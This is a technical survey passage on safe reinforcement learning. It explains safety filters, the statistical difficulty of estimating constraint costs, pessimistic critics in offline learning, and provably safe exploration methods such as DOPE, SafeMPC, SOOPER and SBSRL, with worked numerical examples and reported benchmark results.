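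Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacing unsafe actions and adding a penalty, and prefer projection mainly where a barrier function or predictive controller already exists. This advice seems reasonable for similar problems, but the evidence is narrow, since the pendulum has two state variables and the quadrotor six. In higher dimensions, converting the safe set into the form that the check requires takes too much computation.

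### When nobody has an exact model

One objection to these proofs is that they assume knowledge few designers have. Krasowski and colleagues answer that the model only has to be conservative enough to include everything the real system might do, so a simple model with a generous allowance for error can suffice. They concede that provably safe methods do not apply without such a model. A larger allowance also shrinks the safe set, and a very cautious filter may keep a parked car from ever pulling out.

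The allowance for model error is hard to set on real hardware. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew a real drone, the largest model error they observed was 0.127, but there were many outliers, so they set the bound at 0.052, the average error plus three standard deviations. This is a sensible engineering choice, but the formal guarantee does not cover the outliers. All the policies were flown with the filter, for five flights each. Those trained with the filter and a penalty weight of 1 averaged a return of 316 out of 375. Those trained without the filter averaged 264, or 312 if they were trained with a simple penalty for violations.

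Learned filters replace the model with a safety critic, which estimates from data or simulation whether the system can stay safe. Oh and colleagues trained a critic and a backup policy for the Car robot, whose sensors give more than 40 readings, and used them in two filters. The first relied on the critic's value for each state and allowed some violations, though fewer than CPO or an agent whose episodes ended at the first violation. The second simulated the proposed action followed by the backup policy, and accepted the action only if the simulated car came to a safe stop. Agents with the second filter had no violations in five runs on either of two tasks, and earned at least as much reward as agents without a filter.

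The second filter's backup policy was also learned, but a poor one would only have made the filter reject more actions, without weakening the guarantee. The guarantee required accurate simulation at every decision, so the second filter still needed a model.

*EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested a learned filter that uses no dynamics model on a real robot arm. The arm had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan without spilling any or hitting anything. A critic learns how the probability of remaining safe declines over time. After many steps, this probability is roughly proportional to φ(s) γᵗ, where φ(s) measures the relative safety of the starting state and γ is the fraction of the probability that remains after each step, not a discount factor. A related function scores each possible action.

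At each step, the arm's policy proposed 50 actions, and the filter chose the one with the tenth-highest safety score from its critic. The filtered policy succeeded more often and was safer than a policy trained only on successful demonstrations. Choosing the highest score worked less well because it favoured unusual actions for which the critic had little data. In one unfiltered run, the score fell when the arm gripped the bowl badly, well before the almonds spilled. Jang and colleagues ran only 20 trials per setting, too few to rule out a failure rate of one in ten. The critic also needed 203 recorded failures, which are much harder to collect safely with aircraft than with a bowl of almonds.

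Two papers from 2026 combine learned critics with the older checks. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* searches near the proposed action for one that satisfies a learned barrier condition, and uses a learned fallback if it finds none. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* learns reachability values for a simulated humanoid from its camera and lidar data.

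*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the filter itself with PPO. The reward includes a fixed penalty for each violation and another that grows with the square of the change to the proposed action. The designer again faces the difficulty of choosing how heavily to penalize violations, this time when training the filter.

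## Estimating the cost of a policy from limited data

Multipliers, trust regions and learned filters all compare an estimated cost with a limit. The estimate can be wrong because the agent has run too few episodes, because its critic is biased, or because the data come from a different policy. Running more episodes fixes the first problem but not necessarily the other two.

### Too few episodes

Suppose an agent runs 30 episodes between updates, and the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 50. The standard error of the average cost is then 50/√30, or about 9. If the limit is 25, a policy whose true average cost is 35 will seem to comply in about one batch in seven, and the multiplier will then fall when it should rise. Reducing the standard error to 1 would take 2,500 episodes.

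A multiplier that changes slowly averages out some of the errors in the cost estimates, but choosing a final policy by its estimated cost favours policies whose costs were underestimated. If a designer saves ten policies that each have a true cost of 35 and tests each on 30 episodes, there is a 77 per cent chance that at least one will wrongly appear to meet the limit.

The standard deviation of 50 is an assumption, and fairly high for these benchmarks. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) tested each of its trained methods for 500 episodes. The standard deviation of the cost was between 13 and 25 in a simple navigation task and between 9 and 47, depending on the method, in a harder one with buttons to press. Even with a standard deviation of 25, the standard error for 30 episodes is 4.6.

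A designer needs more data to verify a lower failure rate. If at most 1 episode in 10,000 may end in failure, the designer needs about 30,000 episodes without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the policy meets this limit, since 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If one episode fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

At 20 trips a day, the delivery robot would need more than four years to make 30,000 trips. Even a policy that is twice as safe as required, failing once in 20,000 trips, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. The result applies only to the policy tested, so any later change to the network strictly requires a new test.

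### Why a policy finds the critic's mistakes

To train a cost critic, the algorithm takes a recorded step in which action a led from state s to s′ at cost c. It draws the action a′ that the current policy would choose in s′, and moves the estimated future cost, Q_c(s, a), towards the target:

c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)

The critic can therefore learn from single steps, including old ones, without waiting for an episode to end. But the target contains the critic's own estimate, so an error in the estimate at s′ spreads to the estimate at s.

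Even when a critic's errors average zero, a policy that minimises its estimates learns to prefer actions whose costs are underestimated, just as a planner tends to choose plans whose violations its simulations missed. Suppose ten actions all have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2. On average, the lowest of the ten estimates is about 6.9. That low estimate then enters the targets for earlier states. With γ = 0.99, an underestimate of 0.1 added at every step can grow to almost 10.

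In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained SAC with a learned multiplier and compared the critic's cost estimates with the average cost of 100 test episodes. The critic severely underestimated cost, and the policies often broke the limit. Wu and colleagues explain that errors in cost do more harm than errors in reward. A reward critic is still useful if it ranks actions correctly, but the multiplier update compares the cost estimate with the fixed limit, so even a small error can move the multiplier in the wrong direction.

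Many algorithms train two reward critics and use the lower estimate to counter overestimation. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) leaves this step out of its cost critic because it would add to the underestimation of costs.

### Data from a different policy

Data collected under an old policy provide little information about actions that policy rarely took. Suppose the delivery robot has a log of 1,000 trips, only 10 of them by the fast route, and we want to estimate the cost of taking that route a quarter of the time. The 10 fast trips contain two collisions on average, but there is an 11 per cent chance that they contain none, which would make the fast route look safe. The standard error of the estimate is about 0.03, which is large relative to the true cost of 0.05. About 48 trips under the new policy would give an equally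 precise estimate.

Off-policy methods reuse old steps, so they need far fewer new ones than CPO, but their critics must often evaluate actions for which they have little data.

### Overestimating on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a critic to exaggerate the probability of failure. To the usual squared error they add the term:

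α × (average Q_c for recorded actions − average Q_c for the policy's own actions)

Minimising the critic's training loss raises its risk estimates for actions that the current policy favours and lowers them for actions in the data. The critic therefore overestimates risk most where the policy would otherwise exploit its errors. Before each step, the agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy and looks for one whose estimated risk is below a threshold. If it finds none, it takes the action with the lowest estimated risk.

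Their theorem limits the failure probability of each new policy, and contains a separate term for each source of error:

failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_c / (1 − γ)²

Here χ is the permitted probability, ζ is the sampling error, and Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage. The last term is CPO's allowance for the change of policy. With the values used for CPO earlier, it is about 140, and Δ would have to be 1.4 to cancel it. The theorem explains why overestimation helps, but it guarantees little in practice because a failure probability can't exceed 1.

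The experiments are more encouraging. In simulated tasks with vehicles, a robot arm and a four-legged robot, the method had up to 50 per cent fewer failures during training than earlier methods, with similar or better rewards. CPO and an ensemble of critics also brought failures close to zero, but later in training. Even with χ set to zero, the agent still failed at times, mostly in the first 500 or so episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that some failures are unavoidable because the critic learns only from a signal that the agent has failed.

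An ensemble offers another way to overestimate. Wu and colleagues train several cost critics on the same data and use:

upper estimate = mean + k × standard deviation across the critics

If four critics predict costs of 18, 20, 24 and 30 for an action, the mean is 23 and the standard deviation is 4.6. With a safety margin of k standard deviations added to the mean, the action is within a limit of 25 when k = 0, but just over it when k = 0.5. The CAL algorithm also adds a quadratic penalty like the one in ALaM. The penalty stabilizes the policy, so the agent gathers more data near the best feasible policy. The critics' predictions converge there, and the safety margin shrinks.

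With k = 0, CAL never reached a feasible policy in two of the navigation tasks. A larger k generally reduced cost, but setting it too high also reduced reward. Early in training on one task with rare costs, even the upper estimate did not exceed the true cost. The critics differ only in their initial weights, so they can all underestimate the cost of a hazard that the data barely cover.

CAL has also run on a real advertising platform, where it bid on behalf of 47,244 advertisers, each with a required minimum return on investment. The platform could update the policy only once a week. In the fourth week, CAL generated more than twice the payments of the next best method. It still violated 17.3 per cent of the constraints, compared with 19.5 per cent for that method.

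### Exploring within the cost limit

Off-policy agents often explore by favouring actions that might turn out well. ORAC, from *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), shifts its actions towards a high estimate of reward and a low estimate of cost. This finds good policies, but it has no mechanism to keep the cost within the limit during exploration.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) introduces COX-Q, a method that restricts how exploration changes the agent's actions. When the predicted cost is within the limit, COX-Q shifts the action towards higher reward, but only as far as the limit allows. For example, if the predicted cost is 20, the limit is 25 and a full shift would add 10, it makes only half the shift. When the predicted cost is over the limit, the shift must not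 reduce predicted reward or increase predicted cost. COX-Q also reduces the maximum shift when recent costs exceed the limit. Its critics predict quantiles of future cost, and in some tasks it discards the lowest quantiles to counter underestimation.

Li and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator. The table shows collisions in 2,000 test episodes, as well as collisions and off-road events during training. The version of ORAC here uses the same type of critic as COX-Q, so the methods in the last two columns differ mainly in how they explore.

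| Scenario | Measure | SAC with multiplier | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Test collisions | 194 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Overtaking | Training events | 1,570 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | Test collisions | 33 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| Intersection | Training events | 1,755 | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | Test collisions | 55 | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| T-junction | Training events | 1,965 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

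COX-Q caused at most about half as many training events as ORAC, but more than CAL in every scenario. The gap between 12 and 18 test collisions at the intersection is about the size of its standard error, and each method had only one training run, so we can't tell from this table which of the two drives more safely. ORAC failed to finish in time in 887 of its overtaking tests, while COX-Q always finished in time.

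In these tests, each collision had a cost of 10 and the limit was 0.01, which allows roughly one collision in 1,000 episodes. COX-Q exceeded the limit in all three scenarios. The researchers chose such a strict limit to keep the vehicle in the over-limit region, where the exploration rule is most active. They also turned off the automatic adjustment of the largest shift, because the adjustment would have reduced exploration to nothing.

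In navigation tasks with sparse obstacles, the exploration rule made almost no difference. The critics underestimated cost early in training, so policies exceeded the cost limit whichever rule they used. Li and colleagues conclude that this underestimation is the main bottleneck when costs are rare.

SGPC (safety-guiding policy constraint) changes how the policy learns but not how it explores. When the critic predicts that the policy's action will exceed the cost limit, the algorithm samples up to 63 small changes to the action. It picks the one that best balances a small change against a low predicted excess cost, and trains the policy towards the resulting action. A second multiplier sets the strength of this correction. The multiplier never decreases, so the correction resumes at full strength if the policy later exceeds the limit again.

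SGPC also corrects the critic's average error. If the critic predicts an average cost of 12 while recent episodes averaged 20, the algorithm adds 8 to every prediction. Liu, Zhang and Cong call this a heuristic, because the two averages cover different states and different lengths of time. Adding the same amount to every prediction also can't correct an error confined to a few actions, and choosing the best of many candidates tends to favour those actions.

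The table shows average reward and cost in 500 test episodes for three versions of SAC.

| Task | Cost limit | Multiplier: reward / cost | PID: reward / cost | SGPC: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 25 | 921 / 27.1 | 1,608 / 17.1 | 2,831 / 1.5 |
| PointGoal | 25 | 20.6 / 21.3 | 26.2 / 26.5 | 25.6 / 12.6 |
| PointButton | 25 | 32.6 / 26.9 | 33.2 / 22.0 | 29.4 / 14.4 |
| Hopper | 5 | 756 / 32.7 | 824 / 58.1 | 1,046 / 0 |
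| PointGoal | 5 | 17.6 / 5.1 | 11.4 / 2.9 | 18.7 / 1.8 |

SGPC's average cost was within the limit in all eight tasks at a limit of 25, and in the four tasks with limits of 15 and 5. In the running tasks, it often earned more reward as well. In navigation, it tended to stay well below the limit and give up some reward.

### Learning from a fixed set of records

An agent that learns only from existing records cannot test its estimates by acting. If its critic underestimates the cost of an unfamiliar action, its policy learns to choose that action, and the error remains because the dataset is fixed. An agent that can act will eventually try the action and observe its cost.

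Xu and colleagues point out that the obvious safeguard, keeping the new policy close to the one that produced the data, can conflict with the cost limit. If half of the trips in the delivery robot's log used the fast route, a policy that imitates the log averages 0.1 collisions per trip, twice the limit. Deleting the fast trips makes imitation safe, but the robot then cannot learn the fast route's value.

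Their algorithm, constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ), treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe:

1. A separate network learns which actions are usual in each state of the dataset.
2. When the policy proposes an unusual action, training pushes its estimated cost up towards 1.5 times the limit.
3. The reward critic counts future reward only from actions whose estimated cost is within the limit, and the policy maximises reward under the same rule.

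An action over the limit therefore has a value of zero. This penalizes such actions only because Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative.

CPQ was tested on three simulated robots with a limit on motor torque, using two million recorded steps, half from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one. It stayed within the limit and earned more reward than methods that combined a multiplier with imitation. Its cost was sometimes well below the limit because the detector had misclassified familiar actions as unfamiliar.

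Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) use no unsafe data in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*. They start from a varied policy that they assume never leaves the safe states, and penalise the new policy for departing from it. The starting policy can be an existing controller with some randomness added, or a network trained on safe records. The safety of the result depends on this assumption. Lim and colleagues concede that such a network may still leave the safe states, so they don't use it to collect data.

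### Choosing safe targets with a Gaussian process

Some offline methods let the user request a level of reward and cost. The constrained decision transformer (CDT) is a network trained to reproduce recorded actions, given the history so far and the total reward and cost over the rest of the episode. After training, the user enters a target reward and a target cost, and the network chooses actions based on them. The actual cost can be well above or below the target.

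*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) presents PLS (provably lifetime safe reinforcement learning), a method that leaves the trained network unchanged and searches for the right targets. PLS tests one pair of targets at a time, for 20 episodes each, and fits two Gaussian processes to the results, one for reward and one for cost. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the outcome of an untested setting from the results of similar settings, and gives a standard deviation for each prediction.

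The search starts from low targets that the designer knows to be safe. PLS tests a new pair only if the predicted cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation is within the limit. It first tests uncertain pairs that could enlarge the set of safe targets, then looks for the highest reward within that set. The multiple for test number j is:

√(2 log(N j² π² / 6Δ))

Here N is the number of candidate pairs, Δ is the allowed probability of ever testing an unsafe pair, and π is the constant 3.14. With 100 candidates and Δ = 5 per cent, the multiple for the tenth test is about 5. If the standard deviation is 2 and the limit is 20, the predicted cost must then be below 10.

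The guarantee covers the average cost of every tested pair, not single episodes. It assumes that the Gaussian process models the real costs well. Wachi and colleagues say that a few unsafe tests may occur in practice.

The experiments compared PLS with six offline methods on nine simulated tasks, with a cost limit of 20 and five runs each. In the table, a reward of 0 is for the worst episode in the dataset and 1 is for the best. BCQ and BEAR, which are offline methods that stay close to the data, are used here with a PID multiplier.

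| Method | Tasks within limit | Average reward | Highest average cost, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ with multiplier | 1 of 9 | 0.78 | 27.0 |
| BEAR with multiplier | 3 of 9 | 0.38 | 12.4 |
| COptiDICE | 4 of 9 | 0.45 | 6.6 |
| CCAC | 4 of 9 | 0.56 | 7.6 |
| CDT | 7 of 9 | 0.72 | 2.2 |
| CPQ | 8 of 9 | 0.00 | 3.1 |
| PLS | 9 of 9 | 0.74 | 0.9 |

PLS also met a cost limit of 40 in all nine tasks, using the same trained networks. The comparison with CDT is the most informative, because PLS uses CDT's network and changes only the targets. In Ant-Circle, changing the targets reduced the cost from 2.2 times the limit to 0.8 times, while the reward fell from 0.47 to 0.41. In Hopper, where CDT had been too cautious, the change raised the reward from 0.68 to 0.83.

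However, PLS could run test episodes in the environment and the other methods could not. The results seem to show that a few careful tests are useful, more than that one offline algorithm is better than the others. PLS also finds only the best targets for a given network, and the resulting policy may be far from the best one.

### What pessimism costs

CPQ's average reward of zero shows how much reward an overly cautious method can lose. In one task it incurred no cost but scored −1.01, far below the worst recorded episode. In Hopper it was still unsafe, with a cost three times the limit and a reward of 0.20. Less extreme methods give up less reward. On PointGoal with a cost limit of 15, SAC with SGPC earned a reward of 19.4 at a cost of only 4.1, while TD3 with a PID multiplier earned 24.4 at a cost of 11.5.

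The reward that the delivery robot gives up depends on how much data it has about the fast route. Suppose the slow route is known to be safe, and the robot has had two collisions in ten fast trips. The 95 per cent upper bound on the fast route's risk is 0.51, so a robot that plans with this bound takes the fast route on only a tenth of its trips and earns a reward of 6.4 instead of 7. After 200 collisions in 1,000 fast trips, the bound is about 0.22 and the robot earns 6.9.

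Pessimism leaves no usable policy when even the safest option fails the test. If the robot has no prior knowledge of the slow route and has made 30 slow trips without a collision, the upper bound on that route's risk is still 0.095, almost twice the limit. No mixture of routes passes, so the robot has to stay in the depot. It would need 59 slow trips without a collision before it could set out, and it can't make them while it waits. (Methods that start from a small safe region and extend it belong to "Exploring safely when the dynamics are unknown".)

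## Exploring safely when the dynamics are unknown

An agent needs data to learn which policies are safe, but every policy it runs to collect that data must already be safe. The delivery robot stuck in its depot is a simple case of this problem. CPO and most other methods that learn from experience accept some violations during training. The methods in this section aim to stay within the limit throughout.

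### Why the agent needs prior knowledge

Suppose the robot knows that one of its two routes always ends in a collision and the other never does, but not which is which. If it takes the first route with probability p, its expected number of collisions is p if that route is the dangerous one and 1 − p if it is the safe one. The larger of these is at least 0.5, ten times the limit of 0.05. A better algorithm would not help, because the robot has no data before its first trip.

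Most methods therefore start from a policy that the designer knows to be safe. But an agent that only drives the slow route learns nothing about the fast one, so it must also be able to infer the effects of untried actions from those of actions it has tried. In continuous problems this means assuming that the dynamics are smooth, so that braking from 1.1 metres per second is much like braking from 1. The agent's model must also be calibrated, meaning that its error margins contain the true value as often as they are supposed to.

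### Small finite problems: optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

When there are few states and actions, the agent can estimate every transition probability by counting. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy et al., 2021) assumes a baseline policy whose expected cost C_b is known and below the limit d. The algorithm adds a margin to the estimated cost of each state-action pair, with a larger margin for pairs the agent has rarely tried. A policy must meet the limit with these margins included. On its own, this would discourage the agent from trying anything new, so the algorithm also adds a bonus to the reward of rarely tried pairs.

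The delivery robot can relax its caution as its own trips supply data. If it knows that the slow route is safe but nothing about the fast one, it starts by driving fast on 5 per cent of trips. After 1,000 trips it has driven fast 50 times, with about 10 collisions, and the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk is 0.32. It can now drive fast on 16 per cent of trips. Another 1,000 trips lower the bound to 0.25 and raise the share to 20 per cent. The share gradually approaches the optimum of 25 per cent, and the expected cost never exceeds the limit as long as the bounds hold. (A guarantee that covers every update at once needs slightly wider bounds.)

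Bura and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every policy DOPE runs meets the limit on expected cost. The total reward DOPE loses over K episodes, compared with the best safe policy, grows in proportion to √K, so the average loss per episode halves when K quadruples. The bound on the loss is inversely proportional to d − C_b, the gap between the limit and the baseline's expected cost. It is therefore larger when the baseline is close to the limit and there is little room to explore.

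At first, the safety margins can be so wide that no policy satisfies the constraint, so DOPE runs the baseline policy until they shrink. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, this takes a number of episodes proportional to S²AH⁴/(d − C_b)², where d is the cost limit and C_b is the baseline's cost. One test problem, media streaming over a wireless link, had 21 buffer levels, two service speeds and ten steps per episode. The limit was 5 and the baseline's cost was 1, so the formula gives about 550,000 episodes, before constants and logarithmic factors.

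An earlier algorithm, OptPess-LP, also combined a cost margin with a reward bonus, but in simulation it kept returning to the baseline for long periods. DOPE explored more because it also plans with the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data. Its cost margin is large enough to compensate for this optimism. Neither algorithm violated the constraint. OptCMDP, which has no cost margin, learned fastest in the streaming problem but violated the constraint significantly.

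### The Gaussian process and its confidence band

Counting is impossible when states are continuous, because the agent almost never visits exactly the same state twice. A Gaussian process, the kind of statistical model that PLS used to choose safe targets, shares information between similar situations instead. It relies on a kernel, k(z, z′), a function that measures how strongly the outcomes at two state-action pairs z and z′ are related. From n observations, it predicts a mean and a variance for any new pair z:

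- μₙ(z) = kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y
- σₙ²(z) = k(z, z) − kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k

The vector k holds the kernel values between z and each observed pair, and the matrix K holds those between the observed pairs. The vector y lists the differences between the observed outcomes and the predictions of a prior model, such as a simplified physical model, and σ² is the noise variance.

With the kernel exp(−distance²/2), noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a single observation, the predicted standard deviation is 0.1 at the observed point. It rises to 0.48 half a unit away, 0.80 one unit away, and 0.99 two units away, close to its value of 1 before any data.

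The confidence band contains every function that stays within β standard deviations of the mean:

|f(z) − μₙ(z)| ≤ βₙ σₙ(z), for every z

The true dynamics lie in the band at every point and after every update, with probability at least 1 − δ, if:

βₙ = B + √(2(Γₙ + 1 + ln(q/δ)))

Here q is the number of state variables. Γₙ is the information gain, the largest reduction in uncertainty that any set of this many observations could give. B bounds from above the complexity, as measured by the kernel, of the difference between the true dynamics and the prior model. With B = 1, Γₙ = 10, q = 2 and δ = 5 per cent, β is about 6.4. The band is much wider than the usual two standard deviations because it has to hold everywhere and at all times.

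Designers have to supply B and cannot confirm it from the data. An unexpected patch of ice on the floor changes the friction abruptly, so the true B may be far larger than the designer assumed. The band can then be narrow and wrong where the robot is about to drive.

### Expanding the set of safe policies

Write Fₙ for the set of all dynamics within the bands after n episodes. The agent may run a policy only if it is safe under every one of them:

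J_c(π, f) ≤ d for every f in Fₙ

After each episode, the new data narrow the band, Fₙ shrinks, and more policies pass the test. Suppose a vehicle must be able to stop within 0.3 metres, and its braking deceleration is known only to lie between 2 and 4 metres per second squared. The planner must assume the weakest braking, which limits the speed to 1.10 metres per second. If tests at that speed narrow the range to between 2.8 and 3.2, the limit rises to 1.30. If the true value is 3, knowing it exactly would raise the limit to 1.34.

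An agent that always runs the most rewarding safe policy can get stuck, because the data that would prove a better policy safe may lie in states with little reward, so it must also seek out informative states. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that chooses a policy that is safe under every plausible model and reaches an uncertain state under at least one of them. The agent gathers data at that state if the real system reaches it, and otherwise learns that the model predicting it would do so was wrong. The method learns from one continuous run, without resetting the system, and the paper demonstrates it in car racing and drone navigation.

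Prajapat and colleagues point out that an agent cannot in general discover safe policies that it can reach only through unsafe ones. For example, a vehicle facing a ditch may be safe at low speed, because it can stop, and at very high speed, because it clears the ditch, but not at speeds in between. Guarantees of near-optimal reward therefore apply only to policies connected to the starting set.

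### From SafeMPC to SOOPER

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) builds this idea into a planner called SafeMPC. For each plan, it computes a series of ellipsoids that contain the system's true state at each step with high probability. Every ellipsoid must satisfy the constraints. As in a predictive filter, the plan must end in a region where a backup controller keeps the system safe, and the planner falls back on its previous plan if it finds no new one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system then satisfies the constraints at every step for as long as it runs, which is a stronger guarantee than a limit on expected cost.

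Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC on a simulated pendulum, with a prior model that had the wrong mass and no friction. The planner started with 25 observations from inside the safe region. A horizon of four steps worked best. With one step, the planner could barely leave that region, and with five, the ellipsoids grew so large that it became too cautious. Koller and colleagues fixed β at 2 because the theoretical band can be very wide, so the safety theorem does not strictly cover the experiment.

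Later methods replaced the planner with a trained policy. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022) introduced LAMBDA, which learns a distribution over world models and simulates experience from it. It trains the policy on an optimistic estimate of reward and a pessimistic estimate of cost. LAMBDA needed less data than the methods it was compared with in Safety Gym, but it satisfies the constraints only at the end of training.

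*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to all of training. It first explores only to reduce its uncertainty about the dynamics, using only policies that pass the pessimistic test, and then switches to maximising reward. Under smoothness assumptions, every policy it uses is safe and the final one is near-optimal after a finite number of episodes. A second version handles camera images. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, object that an agent may perform very badly while it explores without regard to reward.

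SOOPER uses a conservative prior policy as a backup. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the action and then follows the prior policy. If the sum is below the limit, the agent takes the action; otherwise, the prior policy takes control. For example, suppose the limit is 25 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 10. Ignoring discounting, it may take an action with an estimated future cost of 12, but not one with 16.

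Finding the worst model in Fₙ exactly is too hard, so SOOPER uses the mean model and adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost of each step. The proof can require a very large weight on this uncertainty. With a discount factor of 0.99, seven state variables, β = 2, noise of 0.1 and a maximum cost of 1, the weight is about 7,200. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add about 7 to the cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1.

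The agent trains in a simulated environment in which an episode ends whenever the prior policy would take over. The agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the prior policy would earn from there, so it has reason to avoid the handover if it can safely do better. It also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which drives exploration. Wendl and colleagues proved that every episode meets the limit on expected cost and that the average loss of reward per episode approaches zero.

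The proof also assumes that, in every state, the prior policy's future cost is no higher than that of the best feasible policy. This is hard to satisfy because a policy trained in a narrow range of states may act unsafely outside it. For example, a policy trained to drive slowly may act unsafely if it takes over at high speed.

SOOPER was the only method tested that stayed within the limit on all five simulated tasks with altered dynamics. The others included CRPO and a learned multiplier, both starting from the same prior policy. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and met the constraint throughout training in five runs.

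### Testing each policy on a set of sampled models

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, try to avoid both the worst-case search and the uncertainty charge. Their method, SBSRL, checks each policy against a finite number of randomly drawn models:

1. Draw M complete dynamics functions, f¹ to fᴹ, from the Gaussian process before collecting any data.
2. Before each episode, clip every function to the current confidence band. Wherever a function lies above or below the band, move it to the nearest edge.
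3. Find the policy with the highest reward under the mean model that has an expected cost of at most d − Δ under all M functions and visits enough uncertain states.
4. Run that policy for one episode, add the data and return to step 2.
5. When no policy satisfies both conditions in step 3, drop the second one and return the policy with the highest reward.

The safety argument requires only one of the sampled functions to be accurate. If M is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one function is within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. We don't need to know which one, because the policy has to be safe under all of them. Clipping moves a function towards a band that contains the true dynamics, so it never takes the accurate function further from them.

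The margin Δ covers the remaining difference between the good sample and the real system:

Δ = ζ √q T² c_max / σ

T is the number of steps in an episode, c_max is the maximum cost per step, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. An error matters less when the noise is large, because noise makes the two predictions harder to tell apart. T is squared because the model can be wrong at each of T steps, and each error can affect the cost of all later steps.

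The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy that SBSRL runs and the one it finally returns have an expected cost of at most d. It assumes that:

- the noise is Gaussian;
- the designer has a prior model and a valid bound B on its error;
- at least one policy stays below the limit, with a margin of more than Δ, under every model that the prior knowledge allows.

The third assumption guarantees that the agent always has something safe to do. The theorem does not limit the cost of a single episode, which can exceed d by chance.

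### Exploration as a constraint

SBSRL's second condition in step 3 sets a minimum for the total uncertainty that the policy is expected to encounter along its path. Exploration bonuses, such as SOOPER's, need a weight, and Vignola and colleagues argue that a poor choice leads to too much or too little exploration. The constraint restricts the agent only when the most rewarding policy would pass through too few uncertain states for the agent to learn enough.

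It also determines when the algorithm stops. If no safe policy can reach the minimum, the model is already accurate along the path of every safe policy. Vignola and colleagues proved that this happens after a finite number of episodes, and that the returned policy is then within ε of the best policy that is connected to the starting set and stays a certain margin below the limit. This second theorem also requires a smooth prior model and a kernel whose information gain grows slowly.

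### Pendulum, cart-pole and race car

Vignola and colleagues first tested SBSRL with Gaussian processes on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright, with a limit on its angular speed. In the other, the pendulum was attached to a cart, and the agent had to swing it upright by moving the cart, with a limit on how far the cart strayed from the centre. SBSRL satisfied the constraint in every episode in five runs of each task and came close to the optimal reward. A version that applied the cost limit only to the mean model violated the constraint in both tasks. This is unsurprising, because a policy that only just meets the limit under the mean model breaks it if the real system is slightly less favourable.

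On the pendulum, SBSRL also reached a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes on pure exploration.

The race car made 60 control decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind a barrier of tyres. Its observations had 45 dimensions, too many for a Gaussian process to handle easily, so Vignola and colleagues used an ensemble of five neural networks. They first trained the networks on 25,000 steps collected with a safe but mediocre policy. The safety constraint limited the kinetic energy lost in collisions but permitted light contact. Over 75 episodes in each of three runs, SBSRL increased the reward and kept the energy loss within the limit. The version that used the ensemble's average prediction lost more energy in collisions during training.

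In five further simulated tasks, including ones with a humanoid and a four-legged robot, SBSRL stayed within the limit in all 25 runs of each task and earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SOOPER. Every run started from data that another policy had collected, and that policy did not have to be safe.

### Thirty samples instead of billions

The number of samples that the safety theorem requires is:

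M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−q(B²/2 + φ)))

Here exp(−φ) is the probability that a random function for one state variable stays within ζ of the prior mean everywhere. With q = 2, B = 1 and δ = 5 per cent, the formula requires roughly 180,000 samples if this probability is about 1 in 150, and about 4 billion if it is 1 in 22,000.

The experiments with Gaussian processes used 30 samples. With the same q, B and δ, 30 samples would be enough only if more than half of all random functions stayed within ζ of the prior mean. That would require a large ζ, which would increase the margin Δ. In an episode of 100 steps with two state variables, noise of 0.1 and a maximum cost of 1, ζ must be about 0.000007 to keep Δ down to 1.

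Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is a worst case for a very general class of problems, and that far fewer samples gave safe policies in practice. They chose 30 samples to match ActSafe's computation. The main experiments also sampled and optimised differently from the theory. The sampler drew each transition separately instead of following one fixed function. The planner, a form of the cross-entropy method, subtracted a fixed penalty for excess cost, so it did not strictly enforce the limit. In a separate test, a version that drew fixed functions from the prior, as in the theory, also had no violations on either task.

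The theorem does not apply to the neural network version. Nothing guarantees that one of the five networks is close to the true dynamics. On cart-pole, five networks were enough to stay safe throughout training, and larger ensembles increased the safety margin but slightly reduced reward.

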